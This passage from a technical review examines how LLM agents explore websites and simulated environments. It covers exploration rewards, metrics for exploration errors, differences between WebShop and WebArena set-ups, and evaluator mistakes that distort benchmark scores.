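| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Only the two strongest models produced notes that helped. Notes from the weak explorers slightly hurt performance, presumably because they were incomplete or distracting. Taking more steps did not guarantee finding more. In ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used nearly all of their 100 steps, but Llama covered 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude covered 89.3%.

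Wide coverage may not be the only reason Claude's notes were so useful. Each model wrote its own notes, and a stronger model probably writes clearer ones and may add things it already knew. Having one model write the notes for all the trajectories would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of note-writing.

Training on task reward alone lowered coverage by about ten points for both Qwen models. Similarly, the first WebShop agent stopped opening second products after reinforcement learning. A less worrying explanation for the drop in coverage is that the task-trained agent had always been given a task before and may not have learned how to act without one. In one bedroom, it replied "done" at its first step, then wrote in its notes that it still needed to explore. The test doesn't show whether the same agent would look around more when it had something to find.

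### Training an agent to explore and then act

Ye and colleagues then trained models with two kinds of rollout. In a task rollout, the agent's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In an exploration rollout, the agent has no task and its reward is its ECC. Both use GRPO, so an exploration rollout counts as good if it covers more than the others in its group. By default, there are five task rollouts for every exploration rollout.

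At test time, the trained agent can attempt the task directly or explore first. If it explores first, it writes a summary $\mathcal{K}$ of the layout, the objects, the rules it discovered and the actions that failed. It then chooses its actions from

$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t, g, \mathcal{K})$$

where $g$ is the task and $c_t$ is the context, as before. The success rates below are again averages over the three simulators.

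| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had trained to explore. With Qwen3-4B, the full method beat ordinary training by 5.6 points. The training itself accounted for 3.3 of those points, which appeared even when the agent went straight to the task, and exploring first added the other 2.3. On ALFWorld, where Ye and colleagues report the variation in their results, exploring first raised success from 90.5% (±1.1) to 92.7% (±1.2), a gain not much larger than the noise.

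Success depended heavily on the mix of rewards. When exploration rollouts outnumbered task rollouts five to one, success on ALFWorld fell to 79.5% for direct attempts and 73.2% after exploring, so exploring first made results worse.

One of the paper's examples shows what a good summary can contain. The trained agent spent 49 steps in the same bedroom where the other agent had replied "done". It tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book and learned that it could carry only one object at a time. It also learned how the simulator responds to an impossible command and that it had to open drawers to see inside them. In a kitchen, an agent with this kind of summary cooled a mug and put it on the coffee machine in seven steps. The task-trained agent took a long time to find the mug, then spent the rest of its 100 steps trying to cool it in a fridge it wasn't standing beside.

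### Tests on websites

Listing checkpoints is harder for a website than for these simulators. In WebShop, a list that included every product would have more than a million entries, nearly all useless for any given request. A list of only the four page types and their buttons would be short enough, but a capable model needs little help with those. Checkpoint lists suit WebArena better, because finding the right function can be part of the task there.

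The closest test is in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025). An agent running on GPT-4.1 explored each WebArena site in ten episodes, each guided by a different persona. A model summarised what every action had done, and another removed the trivial and repeated entries. The agent that did the tasks received the remaining notes. The paper reports that these notes improved performance on its benchmarks, including WebArena.

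*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) explores each site once with a fixed procedure, without a language model choosing the clicks. It tries every distinct link and button on a page, records what each one does and adds new pages to a queue, up to set limits. In a long list of products, it tries only one row, since the others work the same way. When a task arrives, the agent can jump to a few stored pages it has selected as bookmarks, and it can see what the site's menus contain without opening them.

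With an open 32-billion-parameter model and no training, WebChallenger completed 56.3% of WebArena tasks and 51.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The agent also reads pages in sections and fills in a whole form as a single action, so these results don't show how much exploring helped. A procedure that clicks every kind of button would need safeguards on a site where some buttons buy or delete things.

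An agent can store working procedures as well as descriptions. *WALT* (2025) explores a site's functions and turns them into tested tools that the agent can call instead of clicking through each step. Hwang and colleagues list its WebArena score with GPT-5 as 50.1%.

### When does exploring cost more than it saves?

Suppose exploring a site takes $E$ actions and the resulting notes save $s$ actions on each later task. If the agent does $n$ tasks before the notes go out of date, exploring saves actions overall when

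$$n s > E$$

With 50 actions of exploration and 10 saved per task, the agent breaks even at the fifth task.

Exploring first gave the trained Qwen3-4B agent 2.3 more successes per 100 tasks. If it explored for 50 steps before every task, it would spend 5,000 steps per 100 tasks, or more than 2,000 for each extra success. If a single exploration served all 100 tasks equally well, that would fall to about 22 steps. Exploration is less reusable in ALFWorld, because the rooms and objects differ from one task to the next. A website has the same menus for every visitor, so exploring in advance may be more worthwhile on the web than in the simulators where Ye and colleagues tested it.

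Their results don't include a test in which the agent that skips exploration gets the same number of extra steps. The agent could use those steps for a second attempt, for example. It would need to know that the first attempt had failed, though, which exploring beforehand doesn't require.

Exploring too little can be worse than not exploring. When Ye and colleagues limited exploration to 10 steps, the explorer's notes made the agent that received them less successful, even when the explorer had been trained to explore. On a short task such as a WebShop purchase, an exploration long enough to be useful could easily take longer than the task.

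How long the notes stay accurate depends on the site. Yang and colleagues had to drop two of the 15 live sites in their second benchmark, WebVoyager, because redesigns had made the original tasks impossible. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out questions from a web-navigation benchmark because site updates had removed the evidence for the answers. Notes about those pages would have become outdated too. Some notes should stay accurate longer than others, since a shop probably changes its prices more often than the location of its order history.

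Because of such changes, Ye and colleagues argue that agents should explore each new environment instead of relying on stored knowledge. They tested this in ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent must do before using them, and adding similar-looking distractors. The agent that had trained on both rewards and explored first lost the least performance. It explored after the changes, so its notes were current, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly old notes become useless or whether an agent would detect that they had.

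## How can exploration be measured apart from success?

Exploration Checkpoint Coverage works in ALFWorld because a program can list everything in a house. On websites, most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded, and a success doesn't necessarily mean it explored well. Its first query may have put the right product at the top of the results by luck, or it may read product pages so well that it needed to open only one. Failures are just as ambiguous, because an agent that never found the right sneakers counts the same as one that had them on the screen and bought another pair.

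In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured finding the right item separately from finishing the task. They built ten websites that log which items the agent opens, and wrote 1,800 tasks with exactly one right item each. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before trying to complete the task was the right one. Execution success is the share of episodes with successful exploration in which the agent then completed the task.

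| Agent | Tasks completed | Exploration success | Execution success | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 |

The three small agents completed almost the same share of tasks, but UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl and finished the task less often. UI-TARS also took nearly twice as many actions as Fara. The two strongest agents explored far more successfully than the small ones and took fewer actions than GUI-Owl or UI-TARS.

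Exploration defined this way still depends partly on recognizing the right item, because an agent that opens it, rejects it and opens another before buying counts as having failed to explore. But the websites make lucky guesses harder by including, in many tasks, lookalikes whose differences from the right item appear only on their own pages. With three lookalikes instead of one, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the others lost between 26% and 49%.

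### A grid with hidden tasks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, judge every step instead of the whole episode. Their agent moves up, down, left or right through a grid. On each cell, it learns which moves are possible and whether the cell contains a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, so the agent may have to return to a task after completing others elsewhere. The episode ends when the agent completes the final task, called the goal, or has made three moves for every open cell on the map. The tasks have meaningless names, such as "D7UX", which give no hint of where to look.

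A task is pending if the agent has found it and met its prerequisites but hasn't completed it. An unvisited cell here is one the agent knows it can enter but hasn't entered. Pending tasks and unvisited cells determine where a sensible agent could be heading.

| Situation | Useful destinations | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Unvisited cells | Explore |
| The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploit |
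| Other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain | Cells with pending tasks | Exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either |

A move has gain if it enters a useful destination or brings the agent closer to one, and a move without gain counts as an error. Park and colleagues made the rule lenient because they wanted to flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, without assuming that one strategy is best.

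Gain alone can miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two useful destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a record of the agent's path since it last made progress, by entering an unvisited cell or completing a pending task. Let $V$ be the set of cells on that path and $E$ the set of connections between them that the agent has crossed. If $m(v)$ is the number of visits to cell $v$ and $m(e)$ the number of crossings of connection $e$, the stale score is

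$$S = \underbrace{|E| - |V| + 1}_{\text{loops}} + \underbrace{\sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e) - 2,\, 0)}_{\text{repeated connections}} + \underbrace{\sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v) - 2,\, 0)}_{\text{repeated cells}}$$

The first term counts the separate loops in the path. The other two increase only when a connection or cell is used more than twice, because even an efficient explorer has to walk into a dead end and out again. When there is more than one useful destination, a move that raises $S$ is an error even if it has gain. A move that makes progress is never an error, and it restarts the record.

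Park and colleagues count an error as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring and as an exploitation error if it should have been exploiting. If either would have been acceptable, they count the error as both. They then divide each total by the number of steps at which that kind of action was appropriate.

#### An agent that goes back and forth

Suppose four cells lie in a row. The agent has visited the middle two, A and B, and knows it can enter the unvisited cells at either end. It has no pending task. After entering B for the first time, it starts moving between A and B.

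| Move | Cell | Crossings of A–B | Repeated connections | Repeated cells | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | B | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |

There is no loop, since one connection minus two cells plus one is zero. Every move has gain because it brings the agent closer to one end of the row, so none would be an error under the gain rule alone. Under the stale score, four of the six moves are exploration errors. If only the cell beyond B were unvisited, the gain rule would be enough, and every move from B to A would be an error from the start.

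### Does exploration error predict success?

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Success rate fell almost linearly as the logarithm of exploration error rose ($R^2 = 0.947$), while exploitation error explained almost none of the variation in success rate ($R^2 = 0.006$).

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached a 100% success rate but explored differently. In the second half of an episode, Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to a known task. Claude tended to go back through cells it had already visited, even when an equally short route led through new ones.

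Park and colleagues point out that the strong correlation is partly a product of the task. An agent can't complete a task it hasn't found, so poor exploration directly prevents success and leaves few chances to make exploitation errors. Failed episodes probably strengthen the correlation, because a stuck agent keeps making useless moves until the limit, while a successful one stops. Park and colleagues also warn that the error rates depend on the situations each agent gets itself into, and recommend using them to describe behaviour rather than to rank agents.

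In the grid, the agent receives a message whenever it finds a task, so it hardly has to recognize tasks itself. In WebShop, agents that failed often had the right product in their search results, so exploration error should predict success less well there than in the grid.

Websites also have meaningful labels, which can change how an agent explores. When Park and colleagues replaced the random names with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rose from 3 to 9 of 20 episodes and it made exploration errors less often. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still succeeded in 5 of 20, but made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) similarly found that language models can help explore a large set of options with meaningful descriptions by suggesting which ones to try.

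#### A record of visited places

Before every move, Park and colleagues also gave two models a written record of the cells they had visited, the cells they could still enter, and the pending tasks. A simple program compiled the record from messages each model had already received, so it contained no new information.

| Model | Success rate | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|
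| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| With the record | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| With the record | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Each success rate comes from 27 episodes, so the gains are ten and eight episodes. That is a large effect for a summary of the agent's own history, and it supports the earlier suggestion that agents go in circles partly because they can't make good use of a long record. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration also raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, according to the project page for *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*.

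The list of untried places may be the most useful part of the record. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested language models in simulated laboratory experiments, where measurements are noisy and repeating one can be worthwhile, but three of the five models used most of their budget on repeats. A list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, and on real protein data two of the models made much better final choices with it. The loop warnings in *HarnessX*, which came without such a list, helped much less.

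### Four measures on one shopping request

WebShop has no such grid, but an evaluator could measure an agent's exploration there by the number of distinct pages it saw, the share of its page views that were duplicates, the number of items it opened or the number of queries it tried.

The sneaker request from earlier returns 50 results on five pages. The third product matches except for its colour and would earn 0.75. The fourteenth, on page two, is a full match. An agent searches, opens the third product and returns to the list. It goes to page two and opens the fourteenth product, then goes back and opens the seventeenth to compare the soles. It returns to the fourteenth, selects the right colour and buys it.

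The table compares this episode with three others. In one, the first query happens to put the matching sneakers at the top, and the agent buys them at once. In another, the agent opens the fourteenth product but doesn't buy it, looks through all the remaining pages, and buys the forty-first, which comes only in grey and earns 0.75. In the third, the agent searches four times with the same words in a different order, gets the same list each time, and buys the third product. The counts include the initial search page but not clicks on options.

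| | Compares two items | Lucky first query | Browses past the match | Reorders the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pages seen | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Duplicate page views | 40% | 0% | 11% | 67% |
| Items opened | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Queries tried | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best reward among opened items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Measuring exploration by distinct pages gives the highest score to an agent that saw four of its eight pages after it had opened the right sneakers, when there was nothing left to find. The query count favours the agent that learned nothing from three of its four searches.

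The duplicate rate correctly identifies the reordered queries, but it also makes the careful comparison look wasteful. Three of that agent's four duplicates came from going back to a list to reach something else, and the fourth came from going back to the product it bought. A human shopper in WebShop did much the same when asked for a hand-painted pillow cover with a gingko design. The shopper looked at several products, went back to the first and bought it for the full reward, in 17 actions. On the same request, the agent that Yao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning took three actions, never saw a page twice and earned a reward of 0.25.

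The number of items an agent opens is a poor measure of exploration unless we also know which items they were. The agent that opened two items found the right one but left it, while the lucky agent needed to open only one. Trajectory diversity compares repeated attempts, so it wouldn't show how well an agent explored within a single attempt either.

The last row of the table is more informative. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposes splitting an agent's missing reward into an exploration part and an exploitation part, by asking what a perfect decision-maker could have earned from what the agent discovered. Applied to WebShop, let $r$ be the reward the agent earned and $r^*$ the best reward available from any product it opened. Then

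$$1 - r = \underbrace{(1 - r^*)}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{(r^* - r)}_{\text{exploitation}}$$

The agent that browsed past the match lost 0.25 through exploitation, and the one that reordered its query lost 0.25 through exploration. This division uses one of the two weaker oracles that would have clarified the original WebShop results. The division is imperfect, because an agent that sees the right title in a list and doesn't open it has arguably failed to recognise it.

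*SciNav* (2026) splits failed scientific programming tasks in a similar way. In about 84% of them, the agent never produced a correct program, and in the rest it produced one but didn't choose it. *SciNav* calls the larger group exploration errors, but some of those agents may have lacked the skill to write the program. Opening a product page takes no such skill, so the split isolates exploration errors better in shopping tasks.

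An evaluator cannot tell from the shortfall in reward or the page counts whether an agent was lucky in a single episode. Over many tasks, the evaluator could report success separately for tasks where the agent's first results page contained no full match. The evaluator could also compare agents with a simple strategy that has the same step budget, such as opening the first few products on each page. *Failing to Explore* (2026) made this kind of comparison on interactive search problems, and simple strategies consistently beat the language models.

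Park and colleagues' metric would score the four shoppers more sensibly than the page counts do, though not perfectly. Once the agent has opened a full match, the goal is pending and the agent should exploit, so the metric would count going back to the list and opening the seventeenth product as two exploitation errors. That would be fair in the grid, where the agent knows when it has found the goal, but a shopper may need to see a second pair before it can judge the first.

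### Agents that finish but still fail

A WebShop episode ends with a purchase, so the agent has only one final decision to get wrong. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tests agents on questions that require several facts from different pages, such as the deadline for each part of a conference. Training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO raised the share of questions it finished answering from 50.7% to 96.0%, but the share it answered fully correctly rose only from 22.0% to 33.3%. On the 50 test questions that people had checked by hand, the trained agent finished 92% and got 14% right.

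To find out what went wrong in between, the paper defines three failures that an evaluator can look for in the trajectory. For episodes without a fully correct answer, the last two columns give the share that had each failure. An episode can have more than one.

| Failure | Definition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least five similar searches in a row that return nothing new | 31% | 25% |
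| Early stop | An answer in the first half of the allowed rounds that contains less than 60% of the required facts | 14% | 39% |
| Lost evidence | A poor answer although the agent had retrieved at least 80% of the relevant facts | 7% | 18% |

In an example of lost evidence, the agent found separate deadlines for the different parts of a conference, but then wrote "October 21, 2001" for all eight. More exploration would not have helped, because the agent had already found the deadlines. An answer-only score can't distinguish this error from a failure to find them.

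One of the loops began when the agent failed to recognize a relevant page. It was looking for the editorial roles at a database journal and retrieved the page in round 3. The page described the roles in different words from the question, so the agent spent rounds 7 to 12 on variations of the same query and got the same page back. The shopping agent that looped after skipping the "navy" sneakers had the same problem.

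The rise in early stopping may come from the training reward, which gave up to 0.3 for a well-formed answer and 0.5 for productive use of the tools. In one case, the agent received 0.8 for an answer with nothing correct in it. But part of the rise occurred because the agent often gave no answer before training, and an episode without an answer can't count as an early stop.

Whether a stop counts as early also depends on the round limit. With 8 rounds allowed instead of 16, the same trained agent stopped early in only 10% of its failures. Agents typically used seven or eight rounds under either limit, so an answer in round 6 counts as early under the 16-round limit but not under the 8-round one. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) avoids this by counting an action as premature if the agent takes it before completing the required investigation, however many steps that takes, but someone then has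 to specify that investigation for every task.

These checks leave 29% of the trained agent's failures unexplained, but they are more useful than a count of pages or searches because the failures they identify need different remedies. An agent that stops early needs to identify which facts are missing, while one that loses evidence needs to compare its answer with what it has already read.

### What would a website have to expose?

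An evaluator needs only an agent's trajectory to count the pages it visited, but counting the options it left unexplored also requires knowing what else was there.

The simplest requirement is a stable identifier for every page and item, so that a changed advertisement doesn't make an old page look new. The evaluator also needs a list of the actions available on each page. Ordinary links are easy to extract, but a menu's contents may not appear until the agent opens it. On WebShop's results pages, the evaluator can count the remaining pages and products from the total number of results and the page number. The shopper that compared two items saw 20 of the 50 listed products and opened three, leaving three results pages unread and 47 products unopened.

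Most of those 47 products didn't matter, so a useful count also needs some measure of relevance. Chung and colleagues built such a measure into their websites. They list the facts that could help identify the right item for each task, and the facts that each type of page displays. This lets them calculate the share of relevant facts the agent had seen when it committed to a choice. The averages ranged from 76% for Fara to 97% for GPT-5.4.

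This works because the sites were designed around an underlying model that generates every page and records every change. Their data is synthetic, and nothing changes while the agent is looking. A real online shop has personalised recommendations, products that sell out and lists that grow as the visitor scrolls, so two agents may not have the same options to explore.

Search boxes make exploration hard to measure on any site, because an agent can always type another query. Yao and colleagues make this point about WebShop when they explain why a perfect searcher would be harder to build than their choice oracle. An evaluator could count products instead. WebShop's hidden reward can score every product in the shop, so a program could list all the full matches for a request. It could then record how many the agent's queries retrieved, how many appeared on pages the agent read and how many the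 agent opened. On a live site, people would have to judge which products match, and judge again whenever the stock changed.

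## Do higher benchmark scores show better exploration?

Most published comparisons between web agents use a final score. That score can rise because an agent looks in more useful places, or because researchers gave the agent a better model, more attempts or pages that are easier to read. Two papers may also test their agents under such different conditions that their scores can't be compared.

### WebShop results under different conditions

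The experiments described so far all used the name WebShop, but they made different choices on almost every part of the set-up.

| Part of the set-up | Choices |
|---|---|
| Products in the shop | 1.18 million in the original; 1,000 in the code's default settings |
| Results within reach of one query | 50, ten to a page, in the original; 15, three to a page, for EEF; the first page only in *HIPLAN* |
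| Test requests | 50 for LATS; 100 for Reflexion and *HarnessX*; 200 for *HIPLAN*; 500 for the original agents, LASER and SCOPE |
| Step budget | 12 for MAGE; 15 for GiGPO and Self-Guide; 20 for *HarnessX* |
| Attempts that count | One for the original agents; either of two for *HarnessX*; any of three for LaMer; the best of 30 for LATS |
| Reward in training | Partial credit for the original agent; 10 for success and 0 for failure for LaMer; −10 for failure for MAGE |
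| Result reported | Task score and success rate for the original agents, LASER and LATS; full success only for *HarnessX* and LaMer |

Allowing more attempts can by itself raise a score substantially. *HarnessX* reached 76% when a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success $p$, then $1 - (1-p)^2 = 0.76$ and $p$ is about 51%. If the agent solved the same tasks on every attempt, its single-attempt success rate would be 76%. The actual single-attempt rate could be anywhere between the two.

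The fewer the test requests, the more a difference in success rates could be due to luck. A success rate of 35% has a standard error of about 7 points on 50 requests and about 2 points on 500. LATS's six-point lead over repeated ReAct attempts was measured on 50 requests, so it is weak evidence on its own.

#### Why a small shop hardly tests paging

Suppose that $b$ products in the full shop match a query better than the target does. If the small shop is a random selection of 1,000 products that includes the target, the expected number of better matches left is

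$$b \times \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}180{,}000} \approx \frac{b}{1{,}180}$$

A target with 1,000 better matches ahead of it is far outside the 50 results that the full shop returns. In the small shop, it has on average about one product ahead of it, so it appears near the top of the first page. It would take about 11,800 better matches in the full shop to push the target onto page two of the small one. (This is only approximate, because the 1,000 products may not be a random selection and BM25 gives more weight to words that are rare in the catalogue.)

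The small shop's result lists can also be shorter. A word that occurs in 20,000 products in the full shop would occur in about 17 in the small one, so searching for it would fill two pages instead of five.

An agent that never looks past the first page of results or revises its query would lose very little in the small shop, so training there would do little to teach either habit. But the small shop is harder in one way, because it has fewer substitutes and an agent that misses the target is less likely to find another full match.

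### Different versions of WebArena

The full WebArena has 812 tasks, and WebArena-Lite keeps 165 of them. Lite takes less compute to run, but a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on Lite and less than 2 on the full set. Hwang and colleagues' agent, WebChallenger, scored 58.8% on Lite and 56.3% on the full benchmark, so the subset isn't necessarily much easier.

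Other studies drop tasks because some sites are hard to host. *Web$hell* covers 789 tasks because its researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 required. SCOPE's tests covered 134 tasks, the number left when the 31 map tasks are taken out of Lite.

Dropping a site from a benchmark can change both two agents' scores and the gap between them. Hwang and colleagues report results for each site, so readers can estimate the effect of dropping the map site.

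| Model in WebChallenger | All 165 tasks | Map tasks | Without the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 74.2% | About 67% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.8% | 45.1% | About 62% |

GPT-5's lead falls from 9.9 points to about 5.5. Neither agent has changed, but GPT-5 has lost its best site and GLM-4-32B its worst.

### Correct answers that the evaluator rejects

WebArena's evaluator also makes mistakes. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed the 229 tasks that three agents had all failed, out of 684 that didn't use the map. It found 75 with errors in the task or reference answer and another 59 with problems in the evaluation. These 134 tasks are about a fifth of the 684, so even an agent that did everything right would score only around 80%.

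*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked 23 episodes that WebArena had marked as failures and concluded that the agent had succeeded in five. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. With only 23 episodes, the true share of failures that were marked wrongly could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

A larger review shows how these errors can distort a comparison. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks under four conditions and had people review every failure. The agent kept a written memory in all four conditions, and in two it also received a guide to the site with useful routes and required fields but no answers.

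| Condition | Successes by the evaluator | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 |

After review, ten extra steps changed the score of the agent without a guide by only one task. The evaluator's original scores showed a drop of six tasks, which might suggest that more room to explore does harm. However, the review could only raise scores, because nobody checked the episodes that the evaluator had accepted.

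The evaluator can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a question about travel time where the evaluator accepted two parts that added up to 53 minutes, although the correct total was 63. Checks for required phrases carry a similar risk, since an answer can contain the right phrase along with several wrong ones. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports 176 tasks with this kind of check and only 45 that require an exact match.

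Some researchers have corrected errors in the benchmark for their own experiments. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks, including one where the benchmark gave the number of orders as 24 instead of 21, and used its own method of judging answers. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with scores from the original evaluator.

*WebArena Verified* is a more general revision. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced phrase matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer. Agents now return answers in a fixed format, and the evaluator checks the site's stored data when a task requires a change. These revisions reduced wrong rejections by about 11% for the one agent the developers tested. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* page, the new scoring uses no language-model judge.

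The "Hard" subset of WebArena-Verified has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract, but 258 according to ServiceNow's page, so a score on it should be reported with the number of tasks.

### Other explanations for a higher score

Even when two agents run on the same tasks with the same evaluator, one could score higher for reasons other than better exploration, such as its model, the amount of computation it uses, or the way it sees and operates the site.

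#### A stronger model

Steel.dev's leaderboard lists several systems that use tree search on WebArena. WebTactix scores 74.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, Plan-MCTS 55.3% with GPT-5 mini, and WebOperator 54.6% with GPT-4o. WebTactix may have the best search method, but its lead could also come from its model, since each system uses a different one. Kimi K2.5, a single model browsing without external tools, scores 58.9%, higher than Plan-MCTS and WebOperator.

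Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of the model more directly by changing only the main model in WebChallenger. On Lite, WebChallenger scored 46.7% with GPT-4o mini and 68.7% with GPT-5. This 22-point gain is larger than most of the gains attributed to exploration methods on WebArena.

#### More computation

Step budgets are a poor way to match computation between agents. Dihan and colleagues gave WebOperator a search budget of 20 steps per task and had it try three actions from each page. Branch-and-Browse, by He and colleagues, had a budget of 10 steps and tried five actions from each page. These numbers don't show which system made more model calls, because both also call the model to judge pages and plan.

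In WebChallenger, ranking systems by steps can give the opposite order of efficiency from ranking them by tokens. The full system averaged 7.2 steps and processed 47.0 million tokens over the 165 tasks. Without its method for reading pages in sections, it averaged 11.3 steps but processed only 36.0 million tokens. WebChallenger also counts filling in a whole form as one step.

#### A simpler interface

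*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept GPT-4 Turbo as the model and changed only its interface, meaning what it saw and which actions it could take. Success on the full WebArena rose from 16.5% to 43.1%, without example episodes, extra models or a search algorithm.

They first removed actions that the model rarely used or often misused, such as hovering. Then they removed scrolling and gave the model the entire page, because it tended to scroll aimlessly when the link it needed wasn't in view. Next, they cut repetitive page text and carried over only the relevant parts of earlier pages. Finally, they let the agent write a plan, start new branches of it and abandon branches that weren't working.

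The number of times the agent took each action shows how its behaviour changed. These are totals for all 812 tasks.

| Version | Clicks | Scrolls | Returns to the previous page | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 2,328 | 132 | 71 | 6.2 |
| Fewer kinds of action | 7,119 | 370 | 52 | 13.3 |
| No scrolling | 7,033 | – | 100 | 12.7 |
| Shorter page text | 6,890 | – | 56 | 12.0 |
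| Relevant parts of earlier pages | 4,625 | – | 94 | 8.6 |
| Planning (full AgentOccam) | 4,720 | – | 339 | 9.0 |

Some of this looks like better exploration. Once the agent could write and abandon plans, it went back more than three times as often. It rarely used the planning actions, creating 34 branches and abandoning 47, but Yang and colleagues found that it used them mostly to drop a failed approach and try another.

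Other changes made exploration unnecessary. An agent that receives the whole page doesn't have to scroll to search it. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the agent would explore better if it still had to scroll.

Reducing repetition didn't always raise success. Carrying over parts of earlier pages helped the agent avoid repeated actions and shortened episodes by more than three steps, but it lowered success by 3.2 points on shopping tasks and 6.0 points on forum tasks.

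In WebChallenger, a more recent example, GLM-4-32B scored 58.8% on Lite, compared with 19.4% in a plain agent that other researchers often use as a baseline. Hwang and colleagues then removed one part of WebChallenger at a time.

| Version | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.8% | 7.2 |
| Without the memory built by exploring the site | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Without combined actions, such as filling in a form | 49.1% | 9.9 |
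| Without reading pages in sections | 41.2% | 11.3 |

Exploring the site in advance added 7.6 points, or about 12 tasks. This effect is substantial, but it is the smallest of the three effects and about a fifth the size of the 39-point gap between WebChallenger and the plain agent. Episodes were almost the same length with and without the resulting memory, so it apparently helped the agent choose better pages rather than reach them in fewer steps. The benefit was concentrated in shopping and GitLab. Without the memory, success fell from 56.5% to 43.4% in shopping and from 65.5% to 53.1% on GitLab, but did not change on the forum.

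### Scores in late 2026

In early 2026, the best score on WebArena was OpAgent's 71.6%, while people had completed about 78% of tasks in the original tests by Zhou and colleagues. By late November, WebTactix had moved ahead with 74.3%. It solved 594 tasks, but its developers left 13 of the benchmark's 812 tasks out of the total. Counting those 13 as failures lowers its score to 73.2%.

The gap between the best agents and people is now hard to interpret. The human score is based on a subset of the tasks, and *WebChoreArena* estimates that the highest achievable score is near 80%, only a few points above the top score. Faulty tasks could account for much of the remaining gap. NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt also suggest that small differences mean little, since a heavily compressed version scored 50.9% and the uncompressed version 50.3%.

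OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports scores of 65.4% for GPT-5.2 and 67.3% for GPT-5.4 on the corrected benchmark. Success on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, rose from 47.3% to 75.0% between the same two models. Improvement on one kind of computer task evidently doesn't bring equal improvement on another.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark that allows 50 steps per task, leaves more room for improvement. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of tasks. The best agents with a plain harness completed 30.3%, but they ran on other models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the harness.

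Steel.dev's WebShop page lists a top task score of about 75, compared with 82.1 for the experts that Yao and colleagues tested. Agents trained on WebShop have since done much better. SCOPE reached 85.2% on success rate, a separate measure on which the experts reached 59.6%.

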